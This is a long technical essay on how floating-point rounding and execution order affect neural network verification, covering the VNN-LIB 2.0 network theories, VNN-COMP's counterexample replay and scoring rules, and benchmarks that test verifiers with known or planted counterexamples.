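An ONNX file does not fix the order of operations, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, so programs that run it can use different orders. A CPU core that handles eight numbers at once typically keeps eight running totals and combines them at the end. A GPU splits the work among many more threads. Even on one CPU, changing the number of threads can change how a sum is split. *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) compares the libraries that do this work, including Intel MKL, Nvidia CUDA and Apple Accelerate. These libraries offer equivalent functions but give slightly different results.

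The order can also change between two runs on the same machine. Schlögl and colleagues traced such changes to auto-tuning, according to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). Just before inference, the software times several routines for an operation and picks the fastest for that hardware and input shape. A small change in the timings can change its choice. For convolutions on a GPU, the candidates include a plain loop, matrix multiplication, Winograd's algorithm and the fast Fourier transform, according to Cordeiro and colleagues. The last two also rearrange the multiplications, so their results can differ by more than reordering a sum would cause.

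Batch size also matters, because a library may use one routine for a single input and another for a thousand. A gradient attack often runs many starting points as one batch, whereas a replay usually runs one input. The attack may therefore find a violation that the replay doesn't reproduce, even with the same software on the same GPU. Updating a library can also change the result if the new version adds a faster routine.

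Many processors also offer a *fused multiply-add*, which computes $ab + c$ and rounds once, where separate instructions would round twice. Take the network $y = c - wx$ with $c = 1 + 2^{-11}$ and $w = 1 + 2^{-12}$, at the input $x = 1 + 2^{-12}$. The exact product $wx$ is $1 + 2^{-11} + 2^{-24}$. With separate instructions, the computer rounds this to $1 + 2^{-11}$ and gets $y = 0$, which is a violation if the condition for a violation is $y \ge 0$. With a fused multiply-add, it gets the exact answer, $y = -2^{-24}$, which narrowly fails to meet that condition.

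Some GPU modes reduce the precision even though the program declares 32-bit floats. Nvidia's TF32 mode keeps the range of a 32-bit float but only 10 bits of the significand when it multiplies, so neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.001 apart. Consider

$$y = 1.0001\,x - 1.00005$$

at $x = 1$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic gives about 0.00005. In TF32 the weight becomes 1 and the result is about −0.00005. PyTorch has long allowed this mode by default for convolutions on GPUs that support it, so a user can be running it without having asked for it.

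Graph optimisation changes the network before it runs. A common case is a convolution followed by batch normalisation, which multiplies the result by a constant $s$. The software can save a step by multiplying the weights by $s$ in advance. Suppose each result is rounded to three significant digits, the weight $w$ and the constant $s$ are both 1.11, and the input $x$ is 8. The original network computes $wx = 8.88$ and then $1.11 \times 8.88 \approx 9.86$. The optimised one stores $sw \approx 1.23$ and computes $1.23 \times 8 = 9.84$. If an output of at least 9.85 violates the property, only the original network violates it. ONNX Runtime applies such optimisations by default, but users can switch them off.

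Exponentials and other mathematical functions in a network are another source of variation. Cordeiro and colleagues note that mainstream compilers use approximately rounded versions of these functions, and that the versions differ. Software also differs in whether it subtracts the largest score before computing a softmax, which can only be checked in the source code.

### How far the outputs differ

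Yao and colleagues compared GPUs and found that the differences are small for a single operation in 32-bit arithmetic. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, give an example that anyone with the hardware can repeat. They multiply matching entries of two 100 by 100 matrices, one filled with 0.02 and the other with 0.005, and add the 10,000 products. The exact sum is 1. An Nvidia A100 returns about 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 about 0.99999905, which are 15 floats apart. If a sum of at least 0.9999995 violated a property, the A100 would show a violation and the H100 would not.

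Differences can become much larger in a whole network. Wimbauer and colleagues asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. They ran it on three combinations of software and GPU, without random sampling. The last column below gives the lead in score, calculated as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

| Software | Attention routine | GPU | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" | Lead of "Yes" |
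|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 0.3775 | 0.6224 | −0.5 |
| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0 |
| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.5622 | 0.4378 | 0.25 |

Some leads suggest that the scores were in a 16-bit format. In bfloat16, a common choice for language models, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 1/8 apart. If so, the tie in the second row would be ordinary, and the model's answer would depend on how the software breaks ties. Verification benchmarks mostly use smaller networks and 32-bit floats, so differences this large are unlikely there.

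Such differences can change a language model's answer. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the medical language model HuatuoGPT2-7B in its standard form and again split across two GPUs with DeepSpeed, a program for distributed inference. The outputs differed for 25.5% of 48,622 unaltered questions from the MedQA collection and for 45.8% of 16,407 questions from another collection. These rates probably exaggerate how fragile each decision is, because a language model writes its answer piece by piece and one changed word can alter everything after it. The rates also don't show which output was correct.

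The same researchers tested ResNet-18, an image classifier much closer to the networks that verifiers handle. They searched for changes to medical images, of at most 0.03 per pixel, that made the distributed version wrong while the single-GPU version stayed right. The search succeeded for 21% to 27% of the images, depending on the software and the number of GPUs. Because the researchers were looking for disagreements, these rates are little guide to ordinary images, but counterexamples are also unusual inputs. A constraint solver that stops at the first point satisfying $m(x) \ge 0$ can easily return one almost exactly on the boundary, where the machines are most likely to disagree.

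Wang and colleagues then ran only the most sensitive layers in higher precision, such as 32-bit floats, which helped but not reliably. For ResNet-18 the success rate fell to zero. Averaged over 16 combinations of model and software, it fell from 56% to 21%, but for one combination it fell only from 93% to 86%.

Attackers can also use this effect. *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* describes "Chimera examples", inputs designed to make the same model give conflicting predictions with different libraries.

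### Which network is the property about?

If the same file can produce different outputs, a verification query needs to specify which outputs it means.

One option is to define the network's output as the result of exact real arithmetic. Each input then has exactly one output, on every machine and after every software update, so two verifiers that give conflicting results cannot both be right. The real-arithmetic network is also much easier to analyze mathematically. The drawback is that nobody runs it. Jia and Rinard found that networks a verifier had declared safe could still produce violations when run. Conversely, Cordeiro and colleagues note that a counterexample from a real-arithmetic verifier may not exist in the floating-point network, and that researchers have seen this on some of the competition's benchmarks.

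The other answer is the deployed program. This is what matters for safety, because an aircraft acts on the scores its computer calculates. But the program may not return one fixed output. Let $F(x)$ be the set of outputs it can return for the input $x$. If a machine could use any of the 15 orders in the first example, then

$$F(1,1,1) = \{-0.5,\ 0,\ 0.5,\ 1\} .$$

The program is safe only if no output in $F(x)$ violates the property, for any $x$ in the region. A single replay that violates the property therefore confirms the counterexample and proves the program unsafe. If the program's output varies, a replay without a violation doesn't refute the counterexample, because the next run could use a different order of operations and violate the property.

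The two answers can differ only when the real-arithmetic margin is no larger than the possible rounding error. The rest of the system may matter more. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6% difference in accuracy across platforms for a whole image-recognition pipeline, but that figure includes camera noise and image processing, and rounding inside the network is probably a minor part of it. Rounding still matters for verification because a verifier's answer is supposed to be a proof, and even a small gap in a proof can let a violation through.

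A practical compromise is to fix one reference execution and limit the claim to it. The user then has to record the hardware, library versions, number of threads, batch size, precision mode and optimisation settings, and switch off auto-tuning. Even a public reference leaves some of these details unspecified, and the competition's organisers have encountered counterexamples that depend on the hardware.

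A user could also verify the code that runs the network with ordinary software verification tools. This would establish the order of every addition. But it requires the source code of every library involved, and Cordeiro and colleagues report that existing software verifiers struggle with the size and complexity of neural network code.

Integer arithmetic avoids much of this problem. In 32-bit integer arithmetic, $(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}$ is 1 in any order, because integer addition doesn't round. A network that uses 8-bit integers for its weights and activations is therefore easier to reproduce across machines, though many such networks still use floating point to rescale values between layers. Mainstream verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN are designed for real numbers, so checking an integer network usually requires a different kind of solver. The designer also has to round the original weights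 in a way that keeps the network accurate.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Verifiers also calculate in floating point, so rounding can make even their claims about the real-arithmetic network wrong. Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the real-arithmetic network's output, despite rounding in the verifier's own calculations. They call it *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output the deployed floating-point network can produce, including outputs that vary from run to run. Their main result is that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

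They prove this for interval analysis and its variants, the usual ways to make a verifier theoretically sound. The sum from the start of this section shows how it can happen. Suppose the verifier calculates $(2^{24}-2^{24})+1$ with 32-bit intervals. No step needs rounding, so it gets the interval from 1 to 1, which contains the exact answer, as it should. But the deployed program calculates $(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}$ and gets 0, which is outside the interval.

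The problem disappears if the verifier performs the operations in the program's order. The first addition then gives an interval from $2^{24}$ to $2^{24}+2$, and subtracting $2^{24}$ leaves 0 to 2, which contains both answers. Using more precise arithmetic in the verifier makes the problem worse, because it narrows the interval around the exact answer, which makes the interval less likely to contain the program's less accurate answer.

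Szász and colleagues also tested several well-known verification methods, and all of them failed. To mislead the verifiers, they built networks whose behaviour depends on the order and precision of the operations in the deployed system.

Soundness is a claim about all networks, so this one failure disproves it. The result matters most to someone who verifies a network from a supplier they don't trust, because the supplier could have built it to pass. Nobody would train such a network by accident, so the result doesn't measure how often verifiers are wrong about ordinary networks. Murray's search for false certificates is better evidence of that.

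Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is also computationally much harder. A verifier can't feasibly try every order of every sum, but it can use a worst-case error bound that holds for any order, as Murray's certificates do. Such a bound assumes that the hardware uses the stated number format, so a bound for 32-bit floats no longer applies if a GPU switches to TF32.

### How VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the choice explicit

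The first version of VNN-LIB had no way to state which kind of numbers a query was about. In VNN-LIB 2.0, Roy and colleagues make the meaning of the network a parameter of the query language and call this parameter a *network theory*. A network theory lists the available number types and defines which values belong to each. It also assigns every model a mathematical function from inputs to outputs, and defines addition, multiplication and comparisons for each type. A query is satisfiable if some input makes all its assertions true when the outputs come from the functions the network theory assigns.

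Suppose a query about the network from the first example has a region that contains only the point (1, 1, 1). Under a theory that uses real arithmetic, the output is 0.5 and the query is sat. Under a theory that adds 32-bit floats from left to right, the output is −0.5 and the query is unsat. Both answers are correct, and a reader who knows which theory was used can tell what each one means.

Number types also help determine the value of decimal constants, such as the bound 0.1 in $0 \le x \le 0.1$. In VNN-LIB 2.0, both sides of a comparison must have the same type. If $x$ is a 32-bit float, 0.1 must be one too, and the network theory defines which float it stands for. If $x$ is real, 0.1 is the exact decimal. This difference changed the result of the earlier query about $y = \max(x, 0) - b$ from sat to unsat.

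Roy and colleagues construct the real-valued variant from an existing network theory, and the result is also a network theory. Its only number type is `real`. It accepts any model whose input and output shapes match the query, ignores the model's own number types, and treats the model as a function on real numbers. A query must use `real` throughout or not at all. Roy and colleagues did not want to declare existing real-arithmetic solvers non-compliant, so they let query writers explicitly permit real arithmetic.

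Authors may well write `real` everywhere, since most current verifiers can handle only real arithmetic. This would not make the proofs stronger, but users could see that an answer was about the real-arithmetic network and still needed checking on the deployed one. A solver using real arithmetic may also return an input that no float represents exactly, and the replay can then fail even though the solver's answer was correct.

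A network theory for 32-bit ONNX models needs a precise definition of every operator. The standard leaves this, the hardest part, to ONNX, which has no formal semantics. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the ONNX documentation describes convolution in a single sentence. A working group has been preparing precise definitions for a safety-related subset of ONNX since 2024, but by May 2026 it had not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues checked the standard's internal consistency with Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs, but that check cannot supply the missing ONNX definitions.

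The solver takes the network theory from the model file's opset version, not from the query. The opset version identifies the edition of ONNX's operators that the model uses, but not the GPU, the library version or the number of threads, so two machines can read the same opset version from the same file and still give different outputs. A network theory also assigns each model a single function, which doesn't fit a program whose output changes between runs. Someone could write a theory that specifies the order of every addition in one fixed execution, but it would describe only that execution.

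VNN-LIB 2.0 has no rule for transferring an answer from one theory to another. If a solver returns sat under `real`, the user can test the input on the deployed system. If it returns unsat, the user must separately obtain a bound on the rounding error that holds over the whole region.

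## How the verification competition judges counterexamples

The organisers of VNN-COMP mark thousands of answers a year, mostly without knowing the correct ones. The 2026 competition had thirteen tools and 3,618 queries, grouped into 30 benchmarks (sets of related queries). When one tool answers sat and another answers unsat, the organisers have to decide which is right. They used to count the tools' votes. Now they replay the counterexamples, so they also have to decide how to score one that narrowly fails.

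### From voting to replay

In 2021 the organisers settled disagreements by a vote among the tools. The scoring script in the *vnncomp2021 results* repository has a setting, `resolve_conflicts`, that changes how the script handles disagreements.

A vote can give the wrong result when several tools share a weakness. Suppose five tools use the same method of bound propagation and make the same mistake on one type of layer. All five answer unsat, while a sixth finds a real violation and is outvoted five to one. Running the network once on the sixth tool's counterexample would have been enough to overturn that result.

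In 2022 the organisers introduced a standard file format for counterexamples so that one script could read those from every tool. Under the 2025 and 2026 rules, when tools disagree, a sat result counts as correct if and only if the tool that returned it supplies a valid counterexample. To check a counterexample, the organisers run its input through ONNX Runtime and ignore any outputs in the tool's file.

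For each query, one valid counterexample now outweighs any number of unsat answers. But if nobody submits one, every unsat answer counts as correct, whether or not the tool had a sound proof. In 2026 SobolBox got credit for 204 unsat answers in the regular track (the benchmarks that at least half the participants voted to include), although its developer calls such answers unsound.

On a benchmark of 200 queries about small vision transformers, a type of image classifier, ACT answered unsat to every query, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, did so for 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full points. ACT may have been right every time, but the results don't show whether its lead came from a better method or a bug. The benchmark's designers had already removed the queries for which a long gradient attack found a violation, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore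 fail to expose unsound verifiers.

### What a wrong answer costs

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is sat or unsat. An incorrect one costs 150, a larger penalty than in 2022, and a timeout or an answer of unknown earns nothing. If a tool is right with probability $p$, answering has a positive expected value only when

$$10p - 150(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \tfrac{15}{16} = 93.75\%.$$

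A tool should therefore submit a candidate only if it is very likely to pass the replay. The easiest way to check is to run the replay before submitting.

The 2021 scoring could favour tools that skipped that step, because it added two points for the fastest correct answer and one for the second fastest. In an example from that year's repository, nnenum proved an ACAS Xu property in 6.4 seconds and received 12 points, while Venus2 took 10.5 seconds and received 11. The organisers had dropped the bonus by 2025, so an extra run of the network does not lower a tool's score if the tool still finishes before the timeout.

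The organisers then convert points into a score for each benchmark:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{tool's points}}{\text{best tool's points}} .$$

A tool with negative points gets a score of zero. The final result is the sum of the benchmark scores, so each benchmark has the same weight however many queries it contains.

The safeNLP benchmark shows how penalties affect this score. It contains 1,080 queries about small networks that classify sentences. The best tools solved them all and earned 10,800 points. The last column below is the score each tool would have received if it had answered "unknown" wherever it got a penalty.

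| Tool | Correct answers | Penalties | Points | Score | Score with unknown instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 1,047 | 0 | 10,470 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 963 | 86 | −3,270 | 0 | 89.2 |
| nnenum | 841 | 54 | 310 | 2.9 | 77.9 |
| Agate | 162 | 661 | −97,530 | 0 | 15.0 |

Without those 86 penalties, NeuralSAT would also have finished third overall in the regular track. It finished fourth with 1,725.5 points, behind PyRAT with 1,813.6. Another 89.2 points from safeNLP would have brought NeuralSAT to 1,814.7.

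A single penalty matters more in a small benchmark. On safeNLP, it deducts 150 of a possible 10,800 points, which lowers the score by about 1.4. The maximum in *cersyve*, a benchmark of 12 queries about safety certificates for control systems, is only 120 points, so one penalty cancels the points from correct answers to all the other queries. nnenum confirmed three violations in this benchmark but received one penalty, so it scored zero instead of 25.

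The floor at zero also means that once a tool's points on a benchmark are well below zero, further wrong answers don't lower its score. NeuralSAT and Agate have the same score on safeNLP, although Agate has nearly eight times as many penalties. Judging a tool's reliability therefore requires the number of penalties as well as the score.

### Two sets of results for 2025

A replay gives a clear verdict only if everyone gets the same result. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told participants that the organisers, while preparing the report, had found inputs that violated the property on one machine but not on another. Differences in rounding between machines can cause this.

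The organisers therefore scored the competition twice. In one set of results, they accepted a counterexample only if it satisfied the specification exactly, and in the other they allowed a small tolerance. The choice of rule affected only the order of fifth and sixth place. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* identifies the two tools as NNV and nnenum, with NNV ahead in the main ranking.

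The ranking could stay the same even if many individual verdicts changed, because there were only seven tools and their totals may have been far apart.

A more lenient check can lead to more penalties, because accepting a near miss turns every unsat answer to the same query into an error. Suppose one tool submits a near miss, five others answer unsat, and no tool has an exact counterexample. With zero tolerance, the first tool loses 150 points and the other five gain 10 each. With a tolerance large enough to accept the near miss, the first gains 10 and the other five lose 150 each. The tools' combined score is then −740 instead of −100.

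In this example, the score for each unsat answer changes by 160 points depending on the tolerance, even though the five tools' answers stay the same. If those tools proved that the real-arithmetic network satisfies the property exactly as written, the tolerance penalises them for a correct answer. With zero tolerance, the sixth tool can lose 150 points for a correct answer if its counterexample violates the property in real arithmetic but rounding hides the violation in ONNX Runtime.

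### The 2026 rule

For 2026, the organisers changed the scoring so that a tool can earn points for a counterexample that narrowly fails to violate the property, without tools that reported the opposite result being marked wrong.

Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions let a counterexample break the specification's constraints by up to a fixed tolerance, though they don't give its size. They mainly object that such a tolerance can turn an unsat query into a sat one. Two tools can then give opposite answers that are both right, because one solved the original query and the other the relaxed version.

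For example, suppose the network is $y = -|x_1+x_2|$, with both inputs between −2 and 2, and a violation is any output with $y \le -4.00005$. The lowest possible output is −4, so the query is unsat. If a checker allows each input to exceed its limit by up to 0.0001, it accepts the input (2.00003, 2.00003), whose output of −4.00006 is a violation. A proof that no violation exists within the original limits is still correct.

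The 2026 rule allows no tolerance on the input. The organisers run the network on the submitted input with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 and ONNX 1.21.0 under Python 3.12, on a CPU. They then compare the outputs with the original output constraints and put the candidate in one of these classes.

| Input constraints | Output constraints on replay | Class | Points | Can it refute an unsat answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
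| satisfied exactly | satisfied exactly | CORRECT | +10 | yes |
| satisfied exactly | satisfied only with an absolute tolerance of up to $10^{-4}$ | CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE | +10 | no |
| satisfied exactly | not satisfied even with the tolerance | INCORRECT | −150 | no |
| not satisfied | irrelevant | INCORRECT | −150 | no |

In the toy example, the input (2.00003, 2.00003) is now incorrect because it lies outside the region. The input (2, 2) is inside, and its output of −4 falls short of a violation by 0.00005, so it is classed as CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE. The tool that submits it receives 10 points, and so does a tool that proves the query unsat.

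The next table compares the three ways of scoring a dispute in which one tool submits a near miss and no tool has an exact counterexample.

| Treatment of the near miss | Tool that submitted it | Each tool that answered unsat |
|---|---|---|
| accepted as a valid counterexample | +10 | −150 |
| rejected as invalid | −150 | +10 |
| 2026 rule | +10 | +10 |

Two opposite answers to one query can therefore still both earn full points, but the organisers no longer treat the near miss as proof that the query is sat. If a third tool submits an exact counterexample, the unsat answers are wrong, and each tool that gave one loses 150 points.

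This happened at least once in 2026, according to the published totals. The extended track, which holds the benchmarks that fewer than half the participants voted for, includes 50 queries about an adaptive cruise control system. α,β-CROWN answered unsat on 34 of them and sat on the other 16. Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 sat answers, and none of the three tools was penalized. Vibecheck and PyRAT must therefore each have answered sat on at least one query where α,β-CROWN answered unsat. Unless the scoring contains a mistake, those sat answers were near misses, since an exact counterexample would have led to a penalty for α,β-CROWN.

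This conclusion can't be drawn from any other benchmark's totals, but such cases may not be rare, because most conflicts of this kind would not show up in totals. The per-instance table of running times marks penalties with a red cross but has no mark for CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE. So the published tables don't show how many near misses there were, although the classification script must have identified every one.

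### Are full points for a near miss justified?

The organisers award full points in this case because rounding in the reference execution can make a real counterexample look slightly too weak to violate the property, even when the tool has made no error. A penalty of 150 points for a difference in the seventh decimal place would be harsh and would discourage teams from reporting violations close to the boundary.

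But the same tolerance also rewards a tool for answering sat when no violation exists, as in the toy example. Finding a near miss can take one gradient attack, while proving that no violation exists can take a long search. A team that cared only about points could write its tool to answer sat whenever it found an output within $10^{-4}$ of a violation. There is no evidence that any team did so. Giving a near miss zero points, the same as for unknown, would remove this incentive, but a tool would then get no points for finding a real violation hidden by rounding.

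The fixed tolerance also favours networks with small outputs. Dividing all the outputs, and any constants in the output condition, by 1,000 changes none of the network's decisions, but it shrinks a margin of −0.05 to −0.00005, so a candidate that would have brought a 150-point penalty scores 10 points instead.

Replaying the counterexamples a second time in 64-bit arithmetic, with a bound on the rounding error, could settle many of these cases. But this would be much more complicated to run than the 2026 rule, because the organisers would need a bound for every type of layer in the benchmarks.

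Ladner and colleagues call their rule a compromise and acknowledge its limits. The reference execution also rounds, so a candidate extremely close to the boundary may still change class if some numerical detail of the execution changes. Fixing the software versions makes the competition's verdict reproducible, but the definition of validity still depends on the software.

The organisers replay each candidate on the CPU of the hardware that the tool's team chose, so the reference execution can differ between tools. In 2026 ten tools used Amazon's g5 cloud computers, and the other three (nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple) used its m5 computers. If SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN submitted the same input, different processors would replay it. Most candidates have margins far too large for this to matter, but the choice of processor could decide whether a candidate on the boundary counts as CORRECT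 and can refute an unsat answer. Replaying every candidate on the same machine would remove this difference.

### Agate: right answers with invalid evidence

Most of the 2026 penalties had nothing to do with small margins. The new verifier Agate received 955 penalties in the regular track, while the other twelve tools together received 180. Agate's team reported a late bug in the code that processes its counterexamples.

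On ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision benchmark, Agate earned credit for 85 proofs and received 46 penalties:

$$85 \times 10 - 46 \times 150 = 850 - 6900 = -6050 .$$

That gave Agate a score of zero. All 46 penalties were for queries on which other tools had submitted valid counterexamples. If Agate answered sat to them, as its team's account suggests, its answers were right and it lost the points because its counterexamples were invalid. The organisers evidently check a counterexample even when the other tools agree that the query is sat.

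With valid files for those 46 queries, Agate would have had 131 correct answers, 1,310 points and a score of 70.4, placing it eleventh of thirteen on this benchmark, just behind ACT. If it had answered unknown to all 46, it would still have earned 850 points and a score of 45.7. Replaying each file before submitting it would have caught the problem.

The bug probably can't explain every penalty. α,β-CROWN answered unsat to all 194 queries in *nn4sys*, a benchmark about networks used inside computer systems such as databases, and received no penalty. Nobody had a valid counterexample, so Agate's one penalty there can only have been for answering sat. In a benchmark about power grids, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties, which leaves seven queries that could have been sat. Agate received 15 penalties, so at least eight were for sat answers to queries that α,β-CROWN had proved unsat. The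 same calculation for *cGAN*, a benchmark of 21 queries about image generators, gives at least five more such penalties.

If α,β-CROWN's proofs are correct, none of these 14 or more queries had a violation for Agate to write down, so something other than the bug must have gone wrong, perhaps in the search or in the step that merges the network and the specification into one model. This fits the team's statement that the bug "contributed" to the poor result. The bug may still explain most of the 955 penalties, especially the 661 on safeNLP, where 662 queries had real violations.

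Agate's team has since fixed the bug and extended its tests. The organisers have also published their evaluation platform, so a team can run the competition's procedure on its own server in a Docker container (a packaged software environment) and find malformed counterexample files before the competition. The platform is less reliable for near misses, because the team's server may round differently from the organisers' machines.

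### What a penalty count can and cannot show

Ladner and colleagues publish the totals under the heading "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. The count therefore combines several kinds of failure. A tool may have answered unsat when a violation existed, which is a false proof and the most serious error a verifier can make. It may also have answered sat but submitted an input that failed the replay, or no counterexample.

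| Tool | Penalties in the 2026 regular track |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The remaining five tools had none. A tool with 50 missing files would look worse in the table than one with ten false proofs, so the table doesn't rank the tools by soundness.

The per-instance results sometimes show why a tool was penalized. If a query's final result is unsat, no tool submitted a valid counterexample, so any penalty must be for a sat answer with an invalid or missing counterexample. ACT's three penalties on ACAS Xu are of this kind. If the final result is sat, the penalty could be for a sat or an unsat answer. For example, nnenum received one penalty on an ACAS Xu query that seven other tools had shown to be sat, and the published table doesn't show whether nnenum answered unsat or submitted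 an invalid counterexample.

The reason for NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on safeNLP is also unclear. NeuralSAT confirmed violations for 573 of the benchmark's 662 queries with confirmed violations, which leaves 89. The penalties could therefore all be for invalid counterexamples to real violations, but they could also include false proofs. The difference matters to a user choosing a verifier. Publishing each tool's answer next to its penalty, or separate counts for refuted proofs, failed replays and missing files, would settle the question.

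### How software verification handles both kinds of answer

SV-COMP, the annual competition for tools that verify ordinary computer programs, also asks for evidence, called a witness. A violation witness describes a run of the program that reaches the error. A correctness witness supports the claim that the program cannot reach the error, usually with invariants, which are facts that hold every time the program reaches a certain point. A separate tool called a validator uses the witness to find the error again or to redo the proof.

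A correctness witness makes a false proof easier to expose, even if no other verifier finds the bug. VNN-COMP has nothing comparable for unsat answers, and a verifier loses points for a false proof only when a competitor finds an exact counterexample.

This extra checking takes computing time because a validator for correctness witnesses may have to repeat a substantial part of the verification. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports that the organisers lowered the limit for validating one such witness from 15 to 5 minutes of CPU time.

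SV-COMP also evaluates the validators. According to *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (2025), the validation track used witnesses from the competing verifiers and 103 written by hand. The 2026 competition added 17 handmade tasks, with witnesses for programs that never terminate. The organisers can know in advance what a validator should conclude about a handmade witness.

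VNN-COMP could test its replay script in the same way with little effort. Useful test files would include an exact tie under both strict and non-strict inequalities, an input one floating-point step outside its region, and outputs just inside and just outside the $10^{-4}$ tolerance. Running those files on both the g5 and m5 machines would also show whether the hardware changes any verdicts.

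## Testing claims of proof with known counterexamples

A replay can also refute a claim that a verifier has proved a property. If the replay confirms even one input as a counterexample, an answer of unsat is wrong, and nobody has to find the mistake in the proof or know how the verifier works. Such inputs are hard to find because many verifiers run an attack before they begin a proof, and a violation that the attack misses is usually hard for anyone else to find too.

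In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proving every property in a benchmark of small vision transformers, and no tool had a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that these proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. In 2026, ACT also reported proving every property in the benchmark, and again nobody had a counterexample to test the result with.

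### Counterexamples from rounding errors

In an early demonstration in 2020, Jia and Rinard trained two small image classifiers, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. MIPVerify could prove 94.63% of the MNIST images robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images robust to changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. From each dataset, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had declared robust.

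For each image, the search began by darkening it until MIPVerify only just verified it as robust. It then used MIPVerify to find the image in the surrounding region where the correct class had the smallest lead, and made tiny random changes to that image until the network, when run, mislabeled it. The final image had to lie in the region in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, so that its validity as an input did not depend on which of the two was used.

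Jia and Rinard repeated the search with each of five ways of computing the convolutions in PyTorch. The table shows how many of the 32 images in each collection led to a violation.

| Convolution method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
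| GPU, Winograd's algorithm | 7 | 25 |

These are the 82 successes out of 320 mentioned earlier. Winograd's algorithm, which has larger rounding errors than the other methods, accounts for 32 of the 82. Each of those 32 is for a different image, so at least half of the 64 robustness claims were false for at least one way of running the network.

In every case that succeeded, the correct class led by at most 0.00032 before the random changes, and the final image only had to put another class ahead by any amount. With margins this small, all 64 of MIPVerify's claims may still be true of the network in real arithmetic. Jia and Rinard ran the images only in floating point, so their results don't rule this out, but the results do refute the claim that the network is safe when somebody runs it.

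Errors are harder to detect this way in a verifier with looser bounds. CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to support a claim of robustness so close to the boundary.

Jia and Rinard had to build a special network to mislead CROWN. It has two output scores, $u$ and the constant $10^{-7}$. They chose the bias of the ReLU that produces $u$ so that its input never rises above zero in the region. In real arithmetic, $u$ is therefore always 0 there and the constant is the larger score. CROWN confirms this, but verifiers like it merge layers whose ReLUs are always on into a single set of weights, which gives different rounding errors from computing the layers separately. When the network runs layer by layer, rounding can push $u$ above $10^{-7}$ and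 change the label. The search found such inputs for all five ways of running the network.

Later work has found similar failures elsewhere, including Murray's false certificates and the networks that Szász and colleagues built to show that verifiers lack practical soundness. Tsao and Talbot report preliminary results in which several leading verifiers gave unsound answers for numerical reasons. They propose JET, a GPU solver whose interval arithmetic accounts for rounding.

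### Planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built the benchmark SoundnessBench by training networks to contain known counterexamples, which they wanted verifiers' attacks to miss. The benchmark uses random synthetic inputs with 10 to 75 values each and two random labels. For each network they chose 20 inputs, each at the centre of a box that extends by $\epsilon$ (0.2 or 0.5) in every direction. In ten of the boxes they picked a random point $x'$ to become a counterexample. Every coordinate of $x'$ differs from the centre by at least 98% of $\epsilon$, so the point lies close to a corner.

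Training then has two conflicting aims. The network must give the wrong label at $x'$ and the correct label everywhere else that an attack looks. With two classes, the margin $m(x')$ is the wrong class's lead over the correct one, and the loss for the first aim is

$$\max\{0,\ \lambda - m(x')\}, \qquad \lambda = 0.01 .$$

A margin of −0.02 costs 0.03, a margin of 0.004 costs 0.006, and any margin of at least 0.01 costs nothing. (The formula as printed takes the correct class's score at the centre of the box instead of at $x'$. This looks like a slip, since a counterexample needs both scores at the same input.)

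For the second aim, the training runs a gradient attack on all 20 boxes and adjusts the network to resist it. Training against the latest attack tended to undo resistance to earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues kept the attack points from the last 300 rounds and trained on all of them. In a separate experiment on four network settings, keeping only the last 1 or 10 rounds produced no hidden counterexamples, while keeping 300 produced between 5.8 and 10 out of 10 on average.

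The main purpose of the 0.01 target margin is to keep the counterexamples hidden from attacks. Training with an ordinary classification loss keeps widening the wrong class's lead, which makes each counterexample easier for an attack to find. With that loss, the same experiment averaged at most 1.2 hidden counterexamples.

The target margin also gives some protection against rounding. It is 100 times the competition's tolerance for near misses, and rounding errors in such small 32-bit networks are normally far smaller than that tolerance. But training may not reach the target. Zhou and colleagues checked after training that the network gave the wrong label at $x'$, but they set no minimum for the margin. Anyone who wants to use a planted counterexample against a verifier should therefore compute its margin in 64-bit arithmetic first.

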